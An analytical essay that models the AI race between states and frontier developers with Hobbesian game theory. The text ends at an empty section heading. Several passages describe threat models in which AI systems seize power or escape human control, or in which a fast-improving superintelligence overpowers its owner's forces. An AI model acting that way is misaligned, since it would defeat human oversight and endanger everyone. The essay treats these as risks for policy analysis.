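# Game-theoretic readings of Hobbes's state of nature applied to the AI race

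## Hobbes's argument and the games used to model it

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people who live without a common power over them fall into war, even when most of them would rather have peace. Philosophers call this condition the state of nature. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign, a person or assembly with the authority to rule and the strength to enforce its rules on everyone. Since the 1960s, philosophers have restated his argument using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They agree that Hobbes described a trap but disagree about which game models it best.

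Writing about artificial intelligence (AI) now uses the same games. A few companies and two states are competing to build the most capable AI systems, some of the people building them have called for a more measured pace, and no authority stands over both states. This looks like Hobbes's problem. How closely it matches depends on the steps of his argument, which the famous phrase about a war of all against all leaves out.

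### From equality to war

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes begins by arguing that people are roughly equal in ability. They differ in strength and wit, but never by enough to make anyone safe from the rest, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of allies. Hobbes infers that people are also roughly equal in hope, because everyone has some chance of getting what they want and so nobody has a reason to give up in advance. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. In this competition, people usually seek survival and only sometimes pleasure.

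Hobbes next argues that people have reason to distrust each other even without an actual quarrel. Someone who plants a field or builds a good house has to expect that others will join forces to take it, and perhaps the owner's life or liberty too. Once the invaders hold the place, they face the same danger from others. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence", a word that did not mean shyness in 1651. A person who distrusts everyone nearby can wait to be attacked or act first, and Hobbes thinks acting first is more reasonable. He calls this "anticipation", by which he means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until no one else is powerful enough to be a threat. He regards this as no more than self-preservation requires.

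Only then does he mention people who enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security needs. Their presence means that others, who would have been content "within modest bounds", cannot survive for long by defence alone. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, draw attention to this order of exposition. Hobbes has already reached anticipation by the time the conquerors appear, so they aggravate the war and are not its root. The headings in the old-spelling text that Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of Man* reproduces give the chain in seven words: "From Equality Proceeds Diffidence", then "From Diffidence Warre". (Later in the chapter Hobbes lists three causes of quarrel, adding glory, or the wish for reputation, to competition and diffidence.)

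Hobbes uses "war" to mean a "known disposition" to fight, which lasts as long as people have no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is more a tendency to rain over many days than a shower or two. Two neighbours who have not fought in ten years are still at war under this definition if each knows that the other is ready to attack. Much of the damage occurs without any fighting, because nobody farms, builds or trades across the sea when they cannot count on keeping the proceeds.

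Hobbes did not think that the whole world had ever lived in a state of nature at once. To support his account of it, he pointed to what happens to peaceful countries in a civil war, and to his own readers, who carried weapons on journeys and locked their doors at night even though laws and armed officers protected them.

### The first three laws of nature

Hobbes ends the chapter by saying that fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one incline people to peace, and that they can work out the terms by reason. He calls these terms laws of nature, although at this stage no one enforces them. The first is to seek peace wherever there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to be willing to give up the right to everything if others are too, and to keep only as much liberty against others as one would allow them against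 oneself. The third, from the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, is to keep one's agreements.

The second and third laws deal with different obstacles, and much of the later argument over games comes from this difference. The second law is conditional, because Hobbes says a person has no reason to disarm if others will not, since doing so would only make them prey. Such a person is willing to disarm but lacks assurance that everyone else will. The third law concerns a person who has already agreed and might now do better by cheating. For that case Hobbes wants a power that can impose penalties larger than the cheat's expected gain. He also holds that agreements of mutual trust are invalid while either side has reason to fear that the other will not perform.

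### Payoffs, dominant strategies and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, has players, moves open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, so it can reflect concern for strangers as well as money or selfish gain. In the tables below, payoffs run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) and show only the order of preference, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good.

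Each player has two moves, race and restrain. For the inhabitants of Hobbes's state of nature, racing means anticipation and restraint means staying peaceful. With two players and two moves there are four outcomes, and from one player's side they carry four standard letters:

- R, the payoff when both restrain ("reward")
- T, the payoff for racing while the other restrains ("temptation")
- S, the payoff for restraining while the other races ("sucker's payoff")
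- P, the payoff when both race ("punishment")

The analysis of these games relies mainly on two concepts, dominant strategies and Nash equilibria. A dominant strategy is a move that is best whatever the other player does. A player can look for one by holding the rival's move fixed, checking which reply gives the higher payoff, and repeating the comparison for the rival's other move. If the same reply is better both times, it is dominant. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only its own move. An equilibrium is stable in that limited sense and may still be bad for every player.

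### Four games

In each cell the first number is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

In the prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A gets more by racing in either case, so racing is dominant for A and, by the same reasoning, for B. The only equilibrium is the bottom-right cell, where each gets 2, although each would get 3 in the top-left cell. Knowing this does not make mutual restraint stable, because either player could still move from 3 to 4 by racing.

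The assurance game changes one thing: a player would rather share in a peace that holds than take advantage of a peaceful rival.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the best reply to restraint is restraint (4 against 3), and the best reply to racing is racing (2 against 1), so neither move is dominant. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer the first. They can still end up in the second if each fears that the other will race. The game's other name, the stag hunt, comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Some versions rank P above T, but the equilibria are the same as long as R is the highest payoff and P is higher than S.

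Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, so a crash (P) is worse than giving way (S).

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The best reply to a rival who races is now to restrain, and the best reply to one who restrains is to race. In each of the two equilibria, one player races and the other restrains. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it races, but if both race, both get their worst outcome.

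Deadlock, T > P > R > S, is the odd one out.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is again the only equilibrium. But both players like mutual racing better than mutual restraint, so from their own point of view nothing has gone wrong. (Third parties may see it differently.)

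Deadlock gets little attention in writing on Hobbes, but it can appear unintentionally in a model of an AI race. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has single-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which make each round a deadlock. Over the whole race, though, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each, while two who always play unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping that risk. Once the risk passes 9/68, or about 13 per cent, mutual unsafe play is worse for both than mutual safety, and the full race is a dilemma even though the players would gain nothing by agreeing to play safe in a single round.

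Assurance and chicken each have one more equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with odds that make the other player indifferent between its two moves. Those odds depend on how much better one outcome is than another, so they cannot be calculated from the rankings alone.

The four games have similar payoff rankings despite their different outcomes. Swapping the top two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma gives the assurance game, swapping the bottom two gives chicken, and swapping the middle two gives deadlock. A dispute over whether the prisoner's dilemma or one of the other games applies is thus a dispute over a single comparison. For the assurance game, it is whether a player would rather race alone than share in restraint; for chicken, whether being left behind is worse than a race that everyone runs; and for deadlock, whether the players prefer mutual restraint to mutual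 racing. Slomp and La Manna (2009), in *Hobbes, Harsanyi and the Edge of the Abyss*, similarly derive the existing models of Hobbes's argument as special cases of one general game with two players and two moves.

### What each game asks of a sovereign

Readers of Hobbes disagree about which game best models the state of nature. According to Schaefer and Sohn, John Rawls and David Gauthier read it as a prisoner's dilemma. Michael Moehler argues in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009) that the gap between Hobbes's second and third laws points to a lack of assurance, and that the problem of cheating arises only once society exists. Slomp and La Manna propose an unusual version of chicken in which the players lack full information.

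The disagreement matters in practice because a sovereign has a different job in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to change the payoffs. Pomona College's *The State of Nature*, a set of course notes, explains that the state does this by punishing whoever starts a conflict, which lowers the value of anticipating. If we treat the ranks in the first table as amounts and the sovereign deducts 1.5 points from anyone who races, racing against a restrained rival yields 2.5 instead of 4, and racing against a racer yields 0.5 instead of 2. Restraint becomes dominant because it yields more in both cases, 3 and 1 respectively.

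In an assurance game, both players already prefer mutual restraint, so the sovereign only has to make each confident that the other will show it. A fine would do this, but so might something much weaker, such as an inspector whose reports both sides believe. In chicken, someone has to give way and neither player wants to, so an authority that both accept can decide who yields or arrange for them to take turns. In deadlock, a sovereign has nothing to offer the players and can only impose restraint on them for the sake of others or persuade them that they have misjudged their payoffs.

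The same measure can therefore change the outcome of one game but not another. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments will use a new dialogue to share methods for testing AI systems and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. If they are in an assurance game, this information might make restraint possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would not change either side's choice, since each would race even if it knew the other was holding back.

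### From Hobbes's people to developers and states

The AI race has two sets of players. Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other players are states, above all the United States and China. Two-player payoff tables simplify both groups, but especially the developers, since more than two companies lead the field.

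A developer races when it builds and releases more capable systems as fast as it can, with less testing and safety work than it would otherwise think wise. A state races when it pushes its industry and armed forces to do the same and relaxes the safety requirements that would slow them. Restraint means moving at a safer pace, which still allows a good deal of progress. A company that races while its rivals show restraint stands to gain customers, revenue and talent, while a state that does so may hope for military and economic superiority.

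In the AI race, the counterpart of Hobbes's war is a catastrophe that harms everyone regardless of who caused it, for instance because people lose control of a very capable system. The parallel is imperfect because rivals in the state of nature intend the harm they do to one another, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a by-product that no racer wanted, and it could strike the winner as hard as the loser. Two 2025 papers on rival states, *The Manhattan Trap* and *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking), centre on the argument that this danger to the winner pulls T below R and turns the race into an assurance game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The literature on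 AI, like the literature on Hobbes, has not settled on one game.

In late 2026 the United States leads China in the AI race, and both countries are still racing. The research group Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from an American developer, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts the gap in November 2026 at six to nine months and says the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. The two presidents agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement limits how fast either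 country builds AI. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which is listed in the references of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

Hobbes's definition of war fits the AI race rather well. The players are in a race because each can see that the others are ready to go at full speed and has no assurance that they won't, and a month without a major release changes neither fact. But the players may not all want the same prize. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out that Chinese developers are also racing along other axes of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The tables above give both players the same ranking of outcomes, which may not hold for the United States and China, or for two companies.

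### Two levels, perhaps two games

In Hobbes's terms, an American AI company already has a sovereign, because it is subject to courts, legislators and regulators who could fine it for racing, even if they choose not to. The United States and China have no sovereign above them. Hobbes saw states as the clearest standing case of his problem, and wrote that kings are always in the "posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed and spies at work across the border. A model that fits developers may therefore fail for states, because a domestic safety law could change the payoffs of every company it covers, but no comparable law binds both countries.

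The levels also affect each other. A government that fears falling behind a rival state has a motive not to restrain its own developers. If it doesn't restrain them, the companies may be in something like a state of nature even though they have a sovereign. Hobbes's readers were in a milder version of this position, since they locked their doors even though their country had laws and officers.

Hobbes did not think the standoff between kings required a ruler over them all. He observed that their readiness for war protected their subjects' work, so it did not bring the misery that individuals suffer without government. This reasoning depends on the danger staying at the frontier, whereas an AI catastrophe that crossed borders would reach the subjects too.

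## Racing as the dominant choice: the prisoner's dilemma

If the state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma, attacking is each person's best move whatever others do, and peace requires a power that punishes attack. Brian Barry read Hobbes this way in *Political Argument* (1965), as did David Gauthier in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969). Rawls calls the state of nature the "classical example" of the game in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971).

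Rawls also tells the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name. An attorney general questions two prisoners separately. If neither confesses, each spends a year in prison. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years, and if both confess, each gets five. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence by one year if the other keeps quiet and by five years if the other confesses. So both confess and serve five years each, when they could have served one year each by keeping quiet.

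According to Rawls, each prisoner has reason to confess "to protect himself, if not to try to further his own interests". These two motives correspond to the two payoff comparisons that make confessing dominant. The offensive motive is to gain by confessing when the partner stays silent (T > R), and the defensive motive is to avoid the ten years when the partner confesses (P > S). Few readers doubt that Hobbes's people have the defensive motive, but it is much less clear that they all have the offensive one. The same doubt applies to the AI race.

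Gauthier compared the state of nature to international disarmament. Amadae recounts that the prisoner's dilemma was devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that was then using game theory to think about nuclear strategy. An essay on E-IR, a website about international relations, lists the preferences that turn an arms race into a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would like to have more weapons than the other, is terrified of having fewer, and would rather both had few than both had many. The last preference, R > P, explains why both states regret a race that neither will leave.

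For Hobbes's individuals, the right to use force is the equivalent of a weapon. Mintoff explains in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation* that if your neighbour gives up this right, you do better to keep yours and make threats, and if your neighbour keeps it, giving yours up is too dangerous. So you both keep it and live in a "tenuous balance of terror", although you would both prefer a calmer peace.

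Rawls thinks the way out of the prisoner's dilemma is a binding collective undertaking. He calls this the problem of isolation and distinguishes it from the problem of assurance, where people will do their part provided others do theirs. He treats Hobbes as a case of isolation, but he gives the sovereign a crucial role when discussing assurance, because fines maintain everyone's confidence that the rest are complying. So even in Rawls's account, the prisoner's dilemma does not fully explain why a sovereign is needed.

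### Objections from Hobbes's text

Schaefer and Sohn point out that Hobbes's modest people prefer general peace to attacking a peaceful neighbour, which makes R higher than T and rules out the dilemma. The best reply is that Hobbes expected these people to attack too. Even someone who takes no pleasure in conquest becomes safer by mastering a neighbour who is peaceful today but may not be next year. If payoffs include that safety, T could exceed R even for modest people. But this reply works only if R is the payoff from a peace that might end at any time, because a modest person gains nothing by attacking if the peace will last.

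Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, raises a second difficulty, which is that people in a prisoner's dilemma would attack others even if they knew them to be peaceful, whereas Hobbes's people seem to attack because they cannot be sure. Schaefer and Sohn turn this into a test for any model of Hobbes, in which players should choose differently once they are no longer uncertain about each other. The prisoner's dilemma fails this test because its players would make the same choice. A defender can answer that the payoffs already include fear, since fear is what makes being the only peaceful person so terrible. This answer accounts for the fear of being conquered, but it accounts less well for diffidence, which ought to fade when other people prove trustworthy.

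Only some of Hobbes's people enjoy conquest, yet the prisoner's dilemma gives them all the same preferences. Eggers gives the best reply to this objection, although he rejects the dilemma as a complete model. Peaceable people often cannot tell whom they are facing, and a wrong guess may kill them. Eggers thinks they will therefore choose attacking, the move whose worst result is least bad, "as if it were a strict dominant strategy". On this view, the dilemma predicts what everyone does, even if only the conquerors have its payoffs. E-IR's *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* similarly treats Hobbes's account as structural, arguing that even decent people would soon behave like brutes without an authority to call on.

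These replies defend the prediction that people will fight better than they defend the prisoner's dilemma as the explanation. That may be enough for Hobbes's purpose, which Eggers takes to be persuading citizens to obey by making life without government look as bad as possible. But anyone who hopes to prevent the fighting without a sovereign also needs the right explanation, because reassurance would work on a frightened moderate but not on a player with the dilemma's payoffs.

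### The case for racing to AGI

The argument that a country should race to build AGI has the same form:

1. Whoever gets AGI first gains a lasting advantage over everyone else.
2. If the rival holds back, getting it first is easier.
3. If the rival races, a country that holds back will lose, and losing would be ruinous.

The third premise gives P > S, because racing at least offers a chance of avoiding ruin. The first two give T > R, but only for a country that wants the advantage for itself, or that expects a restrained rival to start racing later. A country that only wants to escape domination has no such reason to race against a rival that reliably holds back.

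Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Against racing to AGI* quotes the central passage, in which he writes that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", which is a defensive motive for racing. He then asks whether "we" can maintain "preeminence over the authoritarian powers", and a country might want preeminence even if its rivals slowed down.

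The US government has since backed this view. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. A congressional commission had already recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies winning the AI race against authoritarian states.

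Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while rivals do not brings a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other country is racing or is likely to. An argument from dominance would not need the last assumption, because racing would be best whatever the rival did. The case for racing relies heavily on China's intentions, which suggests that many of its supporters have only the defensive motive and would be willing to hold back if they could be sure that China would too.

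The three premises also don't imply that mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint. That depends on how dangerous a race would be. Some supporters of racing argue that AGI's benefits, such as cures for diseases, are better early than late. They also argue that research on alignment, or making AI systems act as their designers intend, needs more capable systems, both to study and to help with the work. Someone who found these arguments strong enough would rank mutual racing (P) above mutual restraint (R), which would make the game deadlock.

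The offensive motive is easier to believe for companies, since a developer can want more customers and investment without wanting to dominate anyone. A developer that falls behind could also lose its funding and its best staff. But a company has less to win than a country does, and it can sometimes win back the customers it loses. P > S is therefore less certain for a rich company that could survive a slow year than for one that must keep raising money.

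### What Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a payoff table for the racing view and revise it three times as their argument proceeds. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter.

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
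| Cooperation and deterrence make restraint safer | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision concerns risk. The paper describes five kinds of catastrophe, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems might seize power; people might use obedient systems to seize it; a country might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI; a series of smaller shocks might cause society to collapse; or people might gradually hand over control to AI under competitive pressure. Solving alignment would remove only the first. The others need laws, treaties and time for institutions to adjust, and racing shortens that time.

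Racing also makes alignment harder. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it, so they make less progress on safety at every level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become much less useful, because a developer that can't stop without falling too far behind can do little in response to a warning.

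All this may be true without making racing any less dominant. The revision lowers P from 2 to 1, which is still more than 0, and leaves T above R. It deepens the trap and offers no way out. The argument would do more damage if it lowered T, and some of it should, because a system that escapes human control is a danger to a country racing alone too. (On the other hand, a country with no one close behind can afford to be more careful.)

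The second revision does lower T. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would allow a country to dominate the rest. A country whose AI is at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to keep, because spies can steal a finished model and competitors can train their own systems on its answers. In 2025, experts generally rated AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a determined effort by a leading state. The size of the American lead over China depends on how much AI improves in the months between them, so the same number of months would give a larger advantage if progress were faster. But if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, the leading country is also more likely to lose control of them, in which case no country would have the advantage.

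A country about to fall hopelessly behind might also sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* notes that Gregory Kavka had a similar worry about attackers in Hobbes's state of nature. Someone who strikes first shows everyone else that they are the most dangerous person, and the others may decide to deal with them before anyone else.

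With T and R both at 3, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it is as good as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. A country with any doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore race. The game changes in practice only in the last row, where they raise R to 5 because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers. That change depends largely on cooperation being available. They point out that the Cold War rivals cooperated a good deal, but they do not estimate how likely cooperation is now.

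Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country that speeds up may convince others that they have to, even if they had no such plans. In 2025 they did not think that a race to AGI had begun, in the narrow sense of countries acting mainly to get there first, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They argue that if a race was not yet under way, nobody could call it inevitable, and that believing it was inevitable might start one.

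This is a good objection to the fourth assumption of the racing view, but it fits awkwardly with the payoff table. A rival with the dilemma's payoffs would race whatever it saw others do, without needing to be provoked. The objection therefore assumes a rival whose choice depends on what it expects others to do. Even then, our choice must strongly influence the rival's. If we treat the numbers in the first row as amounts and assume that the rival is certain to race if we do, racing gives us 2, while restraint gives us 3 multiplied by the chance that the rival follows our example. Restraint is better only if that chance is above two-thirds.

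Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They allow that human extinction might be much worse than domination by an adversary. If a country believed this and expected that joining the race would raise the risk of extinction enough, its payoff from holding back while its rival raced (S) would be higher than its payoff from both racing (P), and the game would be chicken.

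### If the payoffs are right

If the first row of the table is correct after all, the American and Chinese presidents could promise each other restraint and believe each other completely, and both countries would still race, because trust would only raise the payoff each expected from racing from 2 to 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which supplies information about a rival, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs, and only enforcement would help here.

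Punishment by a sovereign, which *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) calls Hobbes's authority solution, need not be certain to work. In an example from *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, a cheat gets 6 for escaping punishment and −2 for being caught and killed by the sovereign, while honest cooperation is worth 4. If the chance of being caught is 3/8, cheating is worth 3 on average, which is less than cooperating, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Any chance above 1/4 would have the same effect.

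A national regulator could plausibly do this to AI companies. For states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals. Cheating is also harder to deter when the prize is larger. If successful cheating in the example were worth 60 instead of 6, the same penalty would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above 90 per cent. No one could punish a country that had already gained the power to dominate the rest, so the penalty would have to come during the race.

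Payoffs can also change without a sovereign. Rawls notes that the two prisoners would have no problem if each knew the other was a utilitarian, who counts everyone's years in prison equally. If both stay silent, they serve two years in total, and under every other outcome they serve ten. Rival states are unlikely to care about each other that much, but a state that came to see winning as dangerous to itself would have a selfish reason to rank T below R.

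## Restraint that depends on trust: the assurance game

If a player prefers shared restraint to racing alone, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and the player's best move depends on what it expects its rival to do. Michael Moehler thinks this game captures Hobbes's state of nature better than the dilemma does. He bases his argument on the difference between Hobbes's second law (give up your right to everything if others will) and his third (keep your agreements).

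### Assurance first, compliance later

In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Moehler argues that people in the state of nature all want to leave it but hold back because they don't trust each other, which is the problem of assurance. The temptation to break an agreement, which he calls the problem of compliance, arises only after people have founded a society. Hobbes's first law of nature also fits this reading, since it is to seek peace where there is hope of it and otherwise to turn to war, and these are the best replies in an assurance game.

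In Moehler's account, the contract to obey is among the subjects, not between them and the sovereign, and they hand over their right to govern themselves as a free gift. The sovereign must then deal with the "Foole", Hobbes's name for someone who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever they benefit from doing so. Moehler has the sovereign follow what game theorists call a grim strategy, cooperating with a player until that player's first betrayal and never again. A Foole who cheats permanently loses the protection of society, and perhaps life as well. Individuals in the state of nature do not play this strategy against each other.

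This division of labour suits AI companies better than it suits states, because a government could permanently shut a company out of the industry. No sovereign would enforce a treaty between the United States and China, so the assurance game can help them only if neither wants to cheat after signing.

Even a sovereign depends on assurance. According to *Assuring Cooperation*, it makes sense to fear an authority only if enough other people will fear it, because an authority that everyone else ignores cannot punish anybody. So people deciding whether to obey a new ruler are in an assurance game even before the ruler has punished anyone.

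### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose a player thinks its rival will restrain with probability p. On average, restraint is worth pR + (1 − p)S and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

R − T is what a player loses by racing against a rival that turns out to be restrained, and P − S is what it loses by trusting a rival that turns out to race. Solving for p gives the required trust, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is a player's best move:

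required trust = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

Moehler's example has R = 4, T = 3, P = 0 and S = −2. Misplaced trust lowers a player's payoff by 2 and misplaced distrust lowers it by 1, so the required trust is 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds. A player who thinks the rival is equally likely to race or show restraint expects 1 from restraint and 1.5 from racing, and so races. If both players reason this way, each gets 0 instead of the 4 that mutual restraint would have given them.

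Schaefer and Sohn describe this contrast using terms from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who distinguished the equilibrium with the better payoffs ("payoff dominant") from the safer one ("risk dominant"). In a game like Moehler's, where both players have the same payoffs, mutual racing is risk dominant whenever the required trust is above one-half. Which equilibrium is risk dominant does not depend only on how bad mutual racing is. If we subtract 10 from both P and S in the example, war becomes far worse, but being the only peaceful player becomes worse by the same amount, so the required trust is still two-thirds.

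In models where successful strategies spread through a population, the population generally settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium, although some versions often end in cooperation. In experiments, the outcome depends heavily on how a group starts out. Players who can talk to each other nearly always reach the better equilibrium.

Trust is harder to establish in larger groups. In Rousseau's stag hunt, one hunter who chases a rabbit leaves a gap through which the stag escapes. If five AI companies had Moehler's payoffs, and one company that raced could undo the benefit of the others' restraint, each would have to be two-thirds sure that all four rivals would hold back. If the rivals' choices were independent, that would mean about 90 per cent confidence in each. Two states with the same payoffs would each need to be only two-thirds sure of a single rival.

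### Whether the assurance game explains war

Hobbes wanted to deduce war from his premises as a geometer would, but Schaefer and Sohn object that the assurance game does not allow this. Peace is also an equilibrium, so the game shows that war is possible but not that it will happen. Eggers replies that people who fear death enough will attack anyway, and a very low S (the payoff for keeping the peace when the other side attacks) has almost the same effect in the formula for required trust. If S were −100 in Moehler's example, the required trust would be about 99 per cent.

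Another reply relies on Hobbes's definition of war. If a known readiness to fight counts as war, people in an assurance game who lack assurance are already at war. But this reply doesn't explain why they lack assurance, and Hobbes needed to deduce that they would.

The objection matters less for AI, because people who want to stop the race don't need to prove that it was inevitable. The model is attractive because it has a second equilibrium, in which both sides hold back. But with two equilibria, the assurance game cannot explain on its own why the United States and China are racing now. Part of the explanation has to be that each sees the other racing and expects it to continue.

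Schaefer and Sohn also argue that the players fail only because they must choose at the same moment without knowing each other's move. Real people can talk, signal their intentions or take turns. Moehler himself notes that if the first player shows restraint, the second has reason to do the same. In his example, a player who goes first can therefore expect 4 from restraint and 0 from racing, which removes the problem.

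In Hobbes's state of nature, a defender of the model can say that going first is too dangerous, because someone who misjudges a neighbour may not live to correct the mistake. That defence is weaker for AI. A country that slows down can watch how its rival responds and speed up again. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival six months behind that gets most of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped, the rival would need 12 months to catch up. A leader with that much time could afford to go first, provided it could see what the rival was doing. If it still refuses, either it cannot see well enough or it would rather race alone than share in restraint. (Talking may not reveal which, since a player that planned to cheat would also say it wanted restraint.)

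Schaefer and Sohn also object that Moehler leaves aggressive people out of the state of nature. He puts them, along with the Fooles, in what he calls the "extended state of nature", but Hobbes includes them in the state of nature itself. Much the same objection applies to AI. Two governments that both dread an uncontrolled AI system may be in an assurance game, but such a government may instead face a rival that wants supremacy whatever the risk. If the required trust is two-thirds, a government that saw more than a one-in-three chance of facing such a rival would race.

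### Why winning might be dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes the fullest case for treating the AI race between states as an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that whichever state first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, winning is dangerous in three ways.

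One danger is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the leader finished its AI system, gambling that the conflict would stay limited. The leader could avoid this risk only if it kept the project secret, or if its rival was unaware of the stakes or confident of winning. A project of this size would be hard to hide, and a rival unaware of the stakes would not be racing. A rival would be confident only if the race was so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Better security would not remove the problem, because a rival that could not steal the leader's work would have more reason to bomb its facilities.

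Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage, if AI could provide one, would make it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of its owner. And to leave all rivals behind, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would give researchers very little time to develop ways of controlling it.

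The third danger is that the few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country gained over its rivals. That would make a coup much easier. An American project built quickly and in secret might therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

If these dangers push T below R, a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. To illustrate, Katzke and Futerman use payoffs that, read in line with their text, are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, for a required trust of only one-ninth. (Their printed table gives 2 to the state that restrains alone and 0 to the one that races, which must be a slip, because it would make restraint dominant.)

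Restraint is much harder in another example from the same paper, though it is also an assurance game. Suppose American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead. If we score a disaster as −1 and anything else as 0, then R = 0, S = −1, and T and P are both −0.1, so the required trust is 90 per cent.

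Katzke and Futerman say that the required trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is true if only R rises or only P falls. But the second example shows that R − T also matters. When winning the race is only slightly worse than mutual restraint, a state needs to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back before it will do the same.

### What the players would have to believe

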